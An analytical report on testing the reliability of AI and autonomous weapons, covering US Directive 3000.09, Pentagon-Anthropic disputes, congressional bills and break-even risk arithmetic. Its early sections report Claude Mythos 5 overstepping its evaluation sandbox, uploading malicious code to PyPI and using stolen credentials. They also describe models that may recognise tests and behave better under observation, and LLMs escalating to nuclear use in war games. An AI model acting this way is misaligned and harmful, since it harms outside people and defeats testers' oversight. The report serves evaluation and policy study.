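If a model recognises 90% of its tests (*r* = 90%), 3,000 clean tests put the upper bound on its failure rate at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, the clean record provides no evidence. More tests of the same kind would help only if the model failed to recognise some of them. The assessor would also need to know *r*, which is hard to measure because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

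Even specialists with access to the same records can disagree about how much this matters. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), newer Claude models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognising the tests. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from training, but it may not if the models recognised the tests.

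### Mistaking the real world for a test

A model can also make the opposite mistake. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's network. It was told that it had no internet access, but an error in the set-up had given it access.

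Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worried Anthropic most. After reaching the internet, which it described as "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment", it uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) first described the incidents mainly as operational failures in which the models mistook real targets for simulated ones. Later experiments made that explanation less convincing. Researchers showed the evidence from the Mythos 5 incident, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be from real systems. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly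 described the evidence as real after only 1% of its actions.

The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 mentioned more often that the internet might be real, but was about as likely to continue. An unambiguous statement that the target was real stopped it from uploading the software by its original route. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and been reckless in pursuing its task.

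The two errors affect an assessment in opposite ways. A model that recognises tests may behave better on the range than in war, which would make its range record too good. A model that mistakes the real world for a test may do real harm because it treats the harm as imaginary, so a bad result in a simulation might accurately predict its real behaviour. The battery's model could be prone to the second error because armed forces hold exercises so often. During an exercise, it might treat a real airliner as a simulated bomber, the reverse of the November 1979 false alarm.

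The incidents are hard to turn into a failure rate. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of test runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and initially found three incidents involving six runs. That is about 1 in 24,000, but few of those runs may have offered a similar opportunity to attack someone. When Anthropic recreated the main features of the incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

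Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The 30% figure may therefore overstate the danger if these models would recognise a real network, but it may not if they would mistake one for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

In a separate set of tests, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the total number of runs was clearer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. The rate applies to a model that testers had told to hack, with its usual cyber safeguards switched off. Ordinary users would see such behaviour far less often.

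Safety now limits how realistic these tests can be, as it does when the US Navy fires missiles only at unmanned ships. AISI had provided internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on that access and live monitoring. These precautions protect outsiders, but testers may now have less opportunity to see what a model would do with an open connection.

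Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no indication of misbehaviour this severe. None included a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted limits. The company has since added one but expects that other gaps remain.

### War games played by language models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, filling 14 of the 42 leaders' roles.

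On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. They then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's action with a more violent one and told only that model. The table shows how often each model reached each level of escalation.

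| Model | Nuclear signals, such as alerts | Use of battlefield nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice but never chose it deliberately. Both times, a simulated accident turned a less extreme nuclear choice into the maximum, so the model's count of all-out wars depends on whether outcomes or deliberate choices are counted. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

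The study's best-known figure, 95%, is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, not the share in which anyone used a nuclear weapon. Press coverage has often misdescribed it. King's College London describes it as the share of scenarios in which the models threatened nuclear strikes, and *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) also separates signalling from use. Nuclear use was still common. Payne wrote that almost all games included battlefield nuclear weapons, according to *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (Axios, 2026).

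The effect of a deadline may be the most useful result for an assessor. GPT-5.2 used battlefield nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Opponents that had learned to expect restraint were still predicting it just before GPT-5.2 attacked. Payne notes that the deadline games also had different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference. Testing the battery's model both with and without a countdown would still be sensible, because tests without one could miss the conditions in which the model behaves worst.

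These games can't show how likely a model is to start a nuclear war. Claude never reached all-out war in its 14 roles, but that only gives a 95% upper bound of about 19% per game. Even that bound assumes the roles were independent, and two of them belonged to the same game. Payne also chose the scenarios, and a model may play more aggressively when the text resembles a strategy game. Having people play the same game would help show how much of the aggression came from the rules. Payne cites an earlier study of a simulated US-China crisis in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, but also very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

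### Judging a catastrophe without a measured rate

AI companies also have to judge the risk of catastrophes that have never happened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers whether a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could cause catastrophic harm. It supports its assessment with qualitative claims instead of a failure rate. Two of these claims are that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train misaligned ones, and tests of the current models. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the overall risk rating rose to "low" from "very low" in the previous report.

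METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review relied on an internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication but allowed it without removing anything.

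This is a reasonable way to judge a risk that nobody can measure, because if a model can't carry out a catastrophe, how often it would try hardly matters. But the argument weakens as models improve, and a clean record from less capable models can't replace it, because they may have been harmless only for lack of ability. This can become a concern quickly. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a different risk, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI that speeds up AI research was low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

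The argument that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause serious harm would not work for the missile battery. Connecting the model to the launchers would give it that capability. It could then shoot down an airliner without any unusual skill, since one wrong label would be enough.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On 27 February Hegseth directed that the company be designated a "supply chain risk", then quickly signed an agreement with OpenAI, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous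 Killing*.

Anthropic argued that today's leading models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved. The evidence on wording and test recognition supports that doubt, as do the incidents Anthropic disclosed later in the year. A developer can also examine a model's internal workings and test records more closely than most customers can. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty to ban and regulate autonomous weapons, goes further, arguing that such weapons would struggle to distinguish civilians from combatants and that it would be difficult to hold anyone accountable for their mistakes.

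The Pentagon's demand was mainly about who decides how a model may be used. Under "any lawful use", the law and the armed forces' own rules set the limits, and the supplier has no veto. There is a good argument for this, because elected governments are responsible for defence and can test a model in a particular weapon that the supplier may never see. A blanket ban would also still apply if tests showed that a model made fewer mistakes than the crew or software it replaced. But a model can still fail too often in a lawful use, so the Pentagon's position leaves reliability to its own testing.

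Neither side appears to have published a failure rate for a leading model in an autonomous weapon, and any such rate would depend on the model's job. Anthropic's incidents involved many hours of hacking, so they are weak evidence about a model that spends two seconds labelling a track. If the battery's model could order launches, its owners would need strong evidence that it rarely fires on airliners. A model that could only cancel launches proposed by the existing computer could not add any wrong ones, though an enemy might learn to write messages that cause it to cancel correct launches.

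## What does US Directive 3000.09 require of testing?

The US Department of Defense sets out its main rules for testing autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09. The directive is internal policy, not law, so the Department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The Department issued the first version in November 2012, made administrative changes in 2017 and rewrote the text in January 2023. It attributed the rewrite to a decade of change in the world and in its own organisation, and to its requirement to renew directives periodically.

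The 2023 text appears to be the latest public version of the directive, but an update was due by 3 September 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text or announced that it has issued one. The update may be late, or the Pentagon may have kept it private, although it released both earlier versions.

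The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what might change. It attributes the slow adoption of AI to "undue bureaucracy" and calls for rapid deployment. But it requires AI to be robust, which it defines as maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions". The 2023 directive is less demanding, because testers only have to confirm that AI is robust "according to design requirements". If engineers designed the invented battery to resist ten known kinds of jamming, it could meet the directive's requirement by resisting those ten, while the memorandum's definition would also cover kinds they hadn't designed for. The White House gave officials until early October to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI, but these may not become public.

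### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

In 2012 the Department of Defense wrote that testing and training "will ensure" that autonomous weapons work as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. In 2023 it wrote that the same measures "will provide sufficient confidence" of this. The newer wording is closer to what tests can achieve. Three thousand tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the battery's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, provided that test conditions resemble combat, but they don't guarantee that it will work.

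The evidence that the change lowered the standard is weak, because the stated purpose of the detailed testing rules in Section 3 of the directive is still "to ensure" that weapons work as anticipated.

The Department of Defense also narrowed the kind of enemy that testers must consider. The 2012 text mentioned only "adaptive adversaries", but the 2023 text adds "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This limit is sensible in principle, since no weapon could pass a test against every imaginable opponent, and RAND found that many laboratory attacks on military AI would be infeasible in practice. But an impractical attack can quickly become practicable. Finding the weakness in the Go program KataGo took a great deal of computation, but human players could then learn to exploit it. An assessor who dismisses an attack as too difficult should consider whether the enemy would have to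 repeat the difficult part for each attack.

### What Section 3 requires

Section 3 applies to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the Pentagon buys it and whether or not DOT&E, the operational test office, oversees the programme. Each weapon's hardware and software must go through verification, which checks that engineers built what the design specified, and validation, which checks that the design suits the job. The weapon must also undergo realistic developmental and operational tests and repeated cyber tests.

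Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which arises from interactions between parts of a system or between the system and its surroundings. One example is the loop of frequency changes between the battery's radar and an enemy jammer. Testers can't list unanticipated behaviour beforehand, but they can run many systems together and look for it. Section 3 doesn't specify how long they should look.

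For weapons that use AI, tests must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms with new data. This is a reasonable response to an enemy who adapts, because engineers can then quickly repair weaknesses that appear only in use. But repairs require further testing. With the figures used earlier, an assessor who was 80% confident that a repair had made the battery no worse would need about 2,200 more clean tests.

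After each software change, Section 3 requires testers to test the new software enough to show that "critical safety features have not been degraded", using automated tools where feasible, but they don't have to start again. They must also identify any new operating states, meaning new values of the variables that describe the system's status. If an update let the battery keep firing with one of its two radar channels broken, that would be a new state, and DOT&E could order extra tests of it. If the update changed which states can follow one another, DOT&E could order new operational tests of the whole battery. The 2012 version required tests of every new state, while the 2023 version leaves more to DOT&E's direction.

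The rule works only for states that engineers recognise. The time since Patriot's computer last restarted was technically part of the system's state, and it determined whether the battery could find a Scud. A team following Section 3 would have caught the fault if it had tested 100 hours of running as a separate state, but Patriot's designers had not expected such long runs.

After a weapon enters service, its owners must monitor it for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. For the battery, counting the kinds of aircraft it meets would give earlier warning than counting wrong shots, because the mix of aircraft could change before the battery made a mistake. Suppose damaged fighters were 0.2% of the tracks in the battery's 3,000 clean tests but are 2% of its tracks in the first week of a war, and the share of airliners falls by the same amount. By Bishop and Povyakalo's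 method, the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 130.

### Two reviews by senior officials

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. DOT&E evaluates test results for the programmes it oversees and has a seat on the working group that supports the reviews, but its director isn't one of the approvers.

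Before development, the officials must verify that plans exist to test the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions. The standard of testing must match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so a battery beside a civil air route should undergo more demanding tests than one on an empty coast.

The second review, which takes place before fielding, sets no test score below which officials must refuse a weapon, though they would presumably refuse one that had failed its tests badly. The officials verify that the tests "assess" the weapon's performance, reliability and effectiveness, but the only result that the tests must have "demonstrated" is that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Other conditions cover safety features, training and the operators' ability to exercise judgement.

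A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new pair of reviews if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ so much that it falls outside the original approval. The 2012 version of the directive had no such rule. The current rule fits the evidence from Go and Ukraine, where a failure rate became obsolete once the opponent had adapted. But it covers only modified versions, so if an enemy changes its jamming and the weapon stays the same, only the monitoring requirement applies. Even for a modified version, the countermeasures must differ "substantially", and a broadly worded original approval would allow large changes without new reviews.

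Outsiders can't judge how strictly officials apply the directive's requirements, and there is no public record of a review stopping an unreliable weapon. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who declined to comment on the review of "any particular weapon system". The same outlet's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the Department still shares little information.

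### Defences that skip the senior reviews

The invented battery would not need either senior review. The directive exempts operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend a staffed installation against very fast or very large attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. Similar exemptions cover weapons that defend crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones. Officials must record that a weapon qualifies before development and again before fielding, and a commander who wants to use it in another way needs specific approval.

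There is a good case for the exemption. Slow approval of a new version of Phalanx, for example, could leave a ship's crew exposed to missiles the old version can't stop. Defensive weapons like it also fire only at things approaching something they protect, which limits what they can hit by mistake.

The exemption doesn't remove the duty to test, because Section 3 still applies to the battery, including the rules on realistic trials, software changes and monitoring. But it does remove the senior officials' check on whether the tests were good enough, and the new review that might follow if the battery were modified for different enemy countermeasures. If its owners moved it from the air base to a convoy of crewed vehicles, it could remain exempt, even though the range tests had covered a different use.

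The battery qualifies for the exemption mainly because operators can stop it. The directive defines such a weapon as one designed so that operators can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon fails. The battery's operators would have to notice the computer's mistake within a few seconds. Testers could measure how often they do, but the directive sets no minimum, so a battery whose operators catch 10% of its mistakes could have the same exemption as one whose operators catch 80%. The loss of the Tornado in 2003 is one reason this difference matters, because the battery crew that shot it down approved the shot themselves and still relied on a computer that was wrong.

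In "cases of urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior reviews, and the conditions attached to them, for weapons that would otherwise need them. The waiver does not cover Section 3, so the weapons must still be tested, but no senior official has to verify before fielding that the testing took place. Urgent need is also most likely at the start of a war, when an enemy's new tactics make old test results least reliable.

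The 2012 directive's waiver provision expressly excluded the legal review of a weapon. The 2023 provision has no such exception, but a separate part of the directive that the waiver doesn't cover still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, gives the text of a provision that would require the defense secretary to notify Congress about waivers.

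### How much confidence is sufficient?

The directive contains no failure rate, confidence level or number of tests. For the battery, the missing figures could change the amount of testing enormously. With clean results throughout, these programmes would all give some degree of confidence in a low failure rate:

| Claimed failure rate | Confidence | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 50% | About 700 |
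| Below 1 in 1,000 | 95% | About 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 99% | About 4,600 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 95% | About 300,000 |

An official could call any of these sufficient without contradicting the directive. Its definition of failure doesn't narrow the choice much. Officials must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" without making the weapon useless, so the acceptable level depends on how much protection the weapon provides. The directive gives no method for weighing unintended engagements against that protection.

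The Department assigned the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. No such thresholds appear to be public. They may be classified, which would be understandable, because an enemy who knew the accepted failure rate of an air defence would learn something about how to attack it.

A single threshold for all weapons would be a mistake, because missing an incoming mortar shell and shooting down an airliner are very different failures, and a failure rate means little without the operational profile it refers to. But the directive could require every approval to state the claimed failure rate, the confidence in it, the mix of situations tested and the enemy assumed, without prescribing the figures. This information could remain secret, and an inspector or a congressional committee with the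 right clearances could later compare it with what happened.

Like the American directive, the British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), sets no failure rate that every system must meet. It covers AI throughout British defence, not only in weapons. Each main defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level, up to ministers. The main difference for the battery is that British approval depends on a project's risk, whereas the American directive exempts weapons by type. A battery next to a civil air route would therefore probably need approval from more senior people in Britain than in the United States.

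### Fewer people to check the tests

In December 2024, DOT&E issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems that turns some of the directive's general language into instructions. Under the manual, testing continues throughout a system's life and includes the people who use the system. The manual explains how to plan and evaluate tests but doesn't set a pass mark for all weapons.

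Five months later, in May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, from roughly 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. He said that the office did redundant work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang.

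The armed services run most operational tests themselves, so the cuts don't necessarily mean fewer trials, but they do reduce independent scrutiny of the plans and results. That could matter a great deal when the standard is "sufficient confidence", which relies on judgement, and the service that wants the weapon also runs its trials. An outside office with enough experts is one of the few checks on a generous interpretation of that standard. The US Army's assessment of Patriot in 1991, made with the manufacturer's help, is an example of what can happen without such a check.

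The Pentagon has also made it easier to waive its internal rules. In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that treated slow adoption as the greater danger and listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles. The memorandum created a board with power to waive requirements that don't come from a statute, and Directive 3000.09 is one of these. It is unclear whether the board could waive Section 3 or has ever tried, but the directive's own narrow waiver may no longer be the only way to avoid that section's requirements.

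Congress has pushed somewhat in the other direction. LawAI, a legal research organisation, reports that the 2026 defence authorisation act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. The act also creates a steering committee of senior officials to write policy on evaluating advanced AI and reducing its risks.

### The 2027 defence bill

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would put much of the directive into law. The vote was 18 to 9, and the House version separately requires updates to autonomous-weapons policy, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. Congress doesn't appear to have finished the bill. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include strong safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense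 Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The Senate bill would also authorise a new autonomous warfare command, and a Pentagon memorandum of 30 November treated legislation for that command as uncertain to pass (quoted in Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Liang reports that the committee's text largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The table compares that bill as introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), with the two public versions of the directive. The committee may have changed some details of the bill.

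| Subject | Directive, 2012 | Directive, 2023 | Coons-Reed bill, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim of testing | "Will ensure" that weapons work as anticipated | "Will provide sufficient confidence" of this | DOT&E "shall ensure" it |
| Reviewers before fielding | Two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman | One under secretary, who consults the vice chairman |
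| When an approved weapon needs another review | No specific rule | When a modified version differs substantially, including in expected countermeasures | After three years, but similar variants keep their approval |
| Supervised defences | Exempt from senior review but not from testing rules | Exempt from senior review but not from testing rules | Exempt from both |
| Required failure rate | None | None | None |

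The last difference in the treatment of supervised defences is that the bill exempts them from its testing duties. Those duties apply only to systems covered by the bill's general policy, and its list of exceptions removes supervised defences from that policy. This section would therefore impose no statutory duty to test the battery. Section 3 of the directive would still apply to the battery, but only as long as the Pentagon chose to keep that section.

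A three-year approval is also long for a weapon whose opponents adapt. Excalibur's reported hit rate in Ukraine fell from 70% to 6% in six weeks. Like the directive, the bill would require monitoring for changes that make new tests necessary, but it leaves out the directive's rule about expected countermeasures.

Another exception is the closest the bill comes to a quantitative standard. A weapon without continuous human monitoring could be exempted from the general requirements if the defense secretary reviewed it and found it safer and more reliable than approved alternatives that people monitor. The congressional defense committees would have 30 days to object. Comparing a weapon with its alternatives is better than asking whether it is safe in the abstract, but the comparison could take a lot of evidence. If a monitored battery were known to fire wrongly on exactly 1 airliner in 50,000,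 an unmonitored one would need about 150,000 tests without such an error to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse.

Liang reports that the committee's text would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be the most useful part of the bill for anyone estimating failure rates, although calculating a rate also requires a count of the times nothing went wrong. Another provision would require weapons to keep records of how they select targets. If those records included the aircraft that a battery correctly left alone, they could supply that count.

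Under the Coons-Reed text, DOT&E would be responsible for every covered system, including programmes it doesn't currently oversee. It would also have to "ensure" what the 2023 directive requires testers only to have confidence in. With half the staff and a third of the budget it once had, the office could probably do this only by relying heavily on the armed services' own reports.

### Critics and defenders

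Human Rights Watch has criticised the directive for requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them, and considers an internal policy with exemptions and waivers a poor substitute for binding legal limits. The lack of a definition affects testing as well as ethics, because a tester can't check whether operators exercise enough judgement until someone has decided how much is enough. The Senate committee tried to fill this gap by listing features such as supervision, a means of stopping the weapon and manual control. A tester could check that those features exist, but would still have to find out whether operators use them in time.

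Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, is more concerned about haste. In a letter to the Pentagon about the 90-day deadline, he asked how a revised directive would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops. He also pointed out that a friendly-fire incident could lead a foreign government to restrict American access to its bases or airspace. An adversary might therefore provoke one by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

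This strengthens the case for testing the battery against deception. If shooting down one airliner could lead the host country to close the air base, the enemy would gain more from tricking the battery into doing so than from most successful raids. Testers who assume that the enemy only wants to avoid being shot at would never look for such an attack.

Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy when the Department revised it in 2023, has argued that commanders don't want weapons they can't trust. On this view, the armed forces have their own reasons to test thoroughly, and clear rules help them adopt autonomy by showing developers what approval requires. The argument is persuasive for failures that crews see often, since a drone that crashed on every third flight would soon lose commanders' support. It is weaker for a failure that occurs once in 50,000 demands,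 because a commander could use the battery for years and trust it completely. Even frequent failures can go uncorrected for a while, as American submariners found with the Mark 14 torpedo.

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, has defended it as a process for examining new weapons rather than a ban or a general permission. The advantage is flexibility, since a fixed numerical rule written in 2012 would have predated nearly all the evidence about how modern AI fails and might have required the wrong tests. Scharre also warned in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that testing can't remove the risk of surprising failures and that an autonomous weapon may repeat a mistake until someone stops it. That danger is greatest for a large fleet with identical software. The invented country's 40 batteries are such a fleet, but as supervised defences they would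 not go through the senior reviews that Scharre helped to create.

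## How can an uncertain risk from one's own system be compared with an enemy threat?

To compare the danger from an automatic defence with the enemy threat, an assessor has to state both risks in the same unit over the same period, such as expected deaths during ten weeks of crisis. This also makes it possible to check an argument that supporters of such systems often make, that the enemy threat is real and well documented while the danger from their own system is speculative. The assessor also has to choose an alternative to compare the system with. For the invented country's 40 batteries, the alternative to automatic mode is approval mode, so the assessor needs to estimate how many more lives automatic mode would save than approval mode, and how many more wrong shots it would cause.

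### The break-even failure rate

Let *P* be the chance of an attack during the period, and *L* the number of lives that automatic mode would save if the attack came. The expected saving is *P* × *L*. If the fleet classifies *N* friendly and civil tracks at a failure rate of *q*, and each wrong shot kills *h* people, the expected cost is *N* × *q* × *h*. Saving and cost are equal at the break-even failure rate:

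break-even *q* = (*P* × *L*) / (*N* × *h*)

Suppose there is a 10% chance of an attack in the ten weeks, and automatic mode would save 200 lives if one came. In that time the fleet classifies 10,000 friendly and civil tracks, and each wrong shot kills the two crew of a fighter. Automatic mode then saves 20 lives on average, which ten wrong shots would cancel out. Ten in 10,000 is a failure rate of 0.001. By the 3/*N* rule, 3,000 tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this, provided the tests match the crisis.

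If every wrong shot instead destroys an airliner with 200 people aboard, the break-even rate falls to 0.00001, and the fleet needs about 300,000 clean tests. Automatic mode saves 20 lives on average, a tenth of the number aboard one airliner, so it would be worth using only if the fleet had less than about a 10% chance of shooting down an airliner over the ten weeks.

Real traffic includes both kinds of aircraft, so an assessor should add up the expected deaths for each. Approval mode also causes some wrong shots, as the crew that shot down the Tornado showed. Only the extra errors count against automatic mode, so if approval mode fired on 1 friendly or civil aircraft in 5,000, automatic mode could fire on 1 in about 830 and still break even in the example with fighters.

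Counting deaths is convenient but incomplete. Losing the air base might lengthen the war, which would make *L* much larger than the number of people on the base. The formula also treats all deaths alike, although the airline passengers who bear much of the risk may gain nothing from the battery. A government could give their deaths more weight, and the formula would still work.

### Errors every day, benefits only in an attack

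The fleet can fire on the wrong aircraft on any day that automatic mode is on, but automatic mode saves lives only if an attack comes. So the break-even rate depends heavily on when commanders switch the mode on. The table uses the same figures of 200 lives and 1,000 friendly and civil tracks a week.

| When automatic mode is on | Chance of an attack in that time | Break-even rate, 2 deaths per error | Break-even rate, 200 deaths per error |
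|---|---|---|---|
| A whole year | 10% | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 520,000 |
| Ten weeks of crisis | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| One week of the ten, after a warning | 6% | 1 in 170 | 1 in 17,000 |
| A week in which an attack is certain | 100% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |

The third row assumes that intelligence officers can pick out one dangerous week, when 60% of attacks would come. Suppose the fleet's failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 and each error kills two people. Leaving automatic mode on for all ten weeks would save 20 lives on average, but errors would kill 20 people on average. Using it only in the dangerous week would save 12 lives and kill two people on average, a net gain of ten lives, even though the fleet would miss some attacks.

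When an attack is certain, automatic mode can be worth using even with a high failure rate. If a tenth of the traffic were damaged fighters, the 3,000 tests described earlier could not rule out a failure rate of 0.040, or 40 wrong shots in a week. Those shots would kill 80 people, fewer than the 200 that automatic mode would save. But if commanders wait until they are certain of an attack, most of those 200 people may die in the first few minutes.

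### How well is the threat known?

Analysts can learn about an enemy missile's speed, range and warhead from test flights, satellite photographs and wreckage, which helps them estimate *L*. The chance of an attack, *P*, depends on what enemy leaders decide, possibly at the last moment, so analysts can have detailed evidence about the missile and still know almost nothing about *P*.

Even an enemy's weapons can be hard to count. Around 1960 many Americans feared a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in long-range missiles. According to the declassified *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the CIA had estimated in 1960 that the Soviet Union would have 150 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The Army and Navy expected 50, and the Air Force 200. In September 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* lowered the American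 intelligence agencies' estimate of current strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. The CIA's earlier figure had been 6 to 15 times too high. The new information behind this revision, however, strongly supported the agencies' figures for medium-range missiles.

Later in the 1960s, American analysts made the opposite mistake. They failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force, according to CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*. By then they could count existing missiles better, but the number five years ahead depended on Soviet leaders' decisions.

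In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. But they also wrote that they had "low confidence in our ability to assess when Saddam would use WMD", as The Vindicator's *U.S. was 'dead wrong'* reports. A reader who assumed the agencies were equally confident about the whole threat would have missed their doubts about the weapons' use.

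Forecasts of intentions can be accurate, though. Miller (2021) examined close to 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether foreign countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Nearly 80% of those that Miller could check were correct. The assessments went from highly inaccurate in the late 1950s to highly accurate in the 1960s, and Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures. Analysts who forecast a surprise attack on one air base get far fewer chances to learn, and the enemy is trying to mislead them.

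The best evidence for trusting intelligence forecasts comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made over about six years using numerical probabilities. About 94% of the forecasts gave the actual outcome better than even odds. The analysts were also underconfident. Events they considered likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found the same pattern in about 2,000 forecasts that used words such as "likely".

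Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found nearly the opposite. In surveys at four military colleges, 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners made 63,130 judgements, most about current facts and some about future events. Statements they considered 90% likely to be true were true only 57% of the time. About two-thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering "50%" to every question. They were especially prone to believe false statements, which in a crisis could mean seeing preparations for an attack where there were none.

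The two results probably differ because the Canadian forecasts came from finished intelligence reports, while Friedman's officials answered 30 to 40 questions in one sitting. The Canadian record is therefore a better guide to the accuracy of a considered intelligence forecast, and Friedman's results to that of a commander's own guess. Neither includes enough surprise attacks to show how well anyone predicts them.

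This difference can change the break-even rate by a factor of about 40. When Friedman's officials gave a statement a 10% chance, it was true 32% of the time. The formula that best corrected the Canadian forecasts turns a stated 10% into just under 1%. In the example with fighters, the break-even rate is about 1 in 310 if the fleet's 10% chance of attack is really 32%, and about 1 in 13,000 if it is really just under 1%. These corrections come from other kinds of question, so an assessor shouldn't apply them mechanically.

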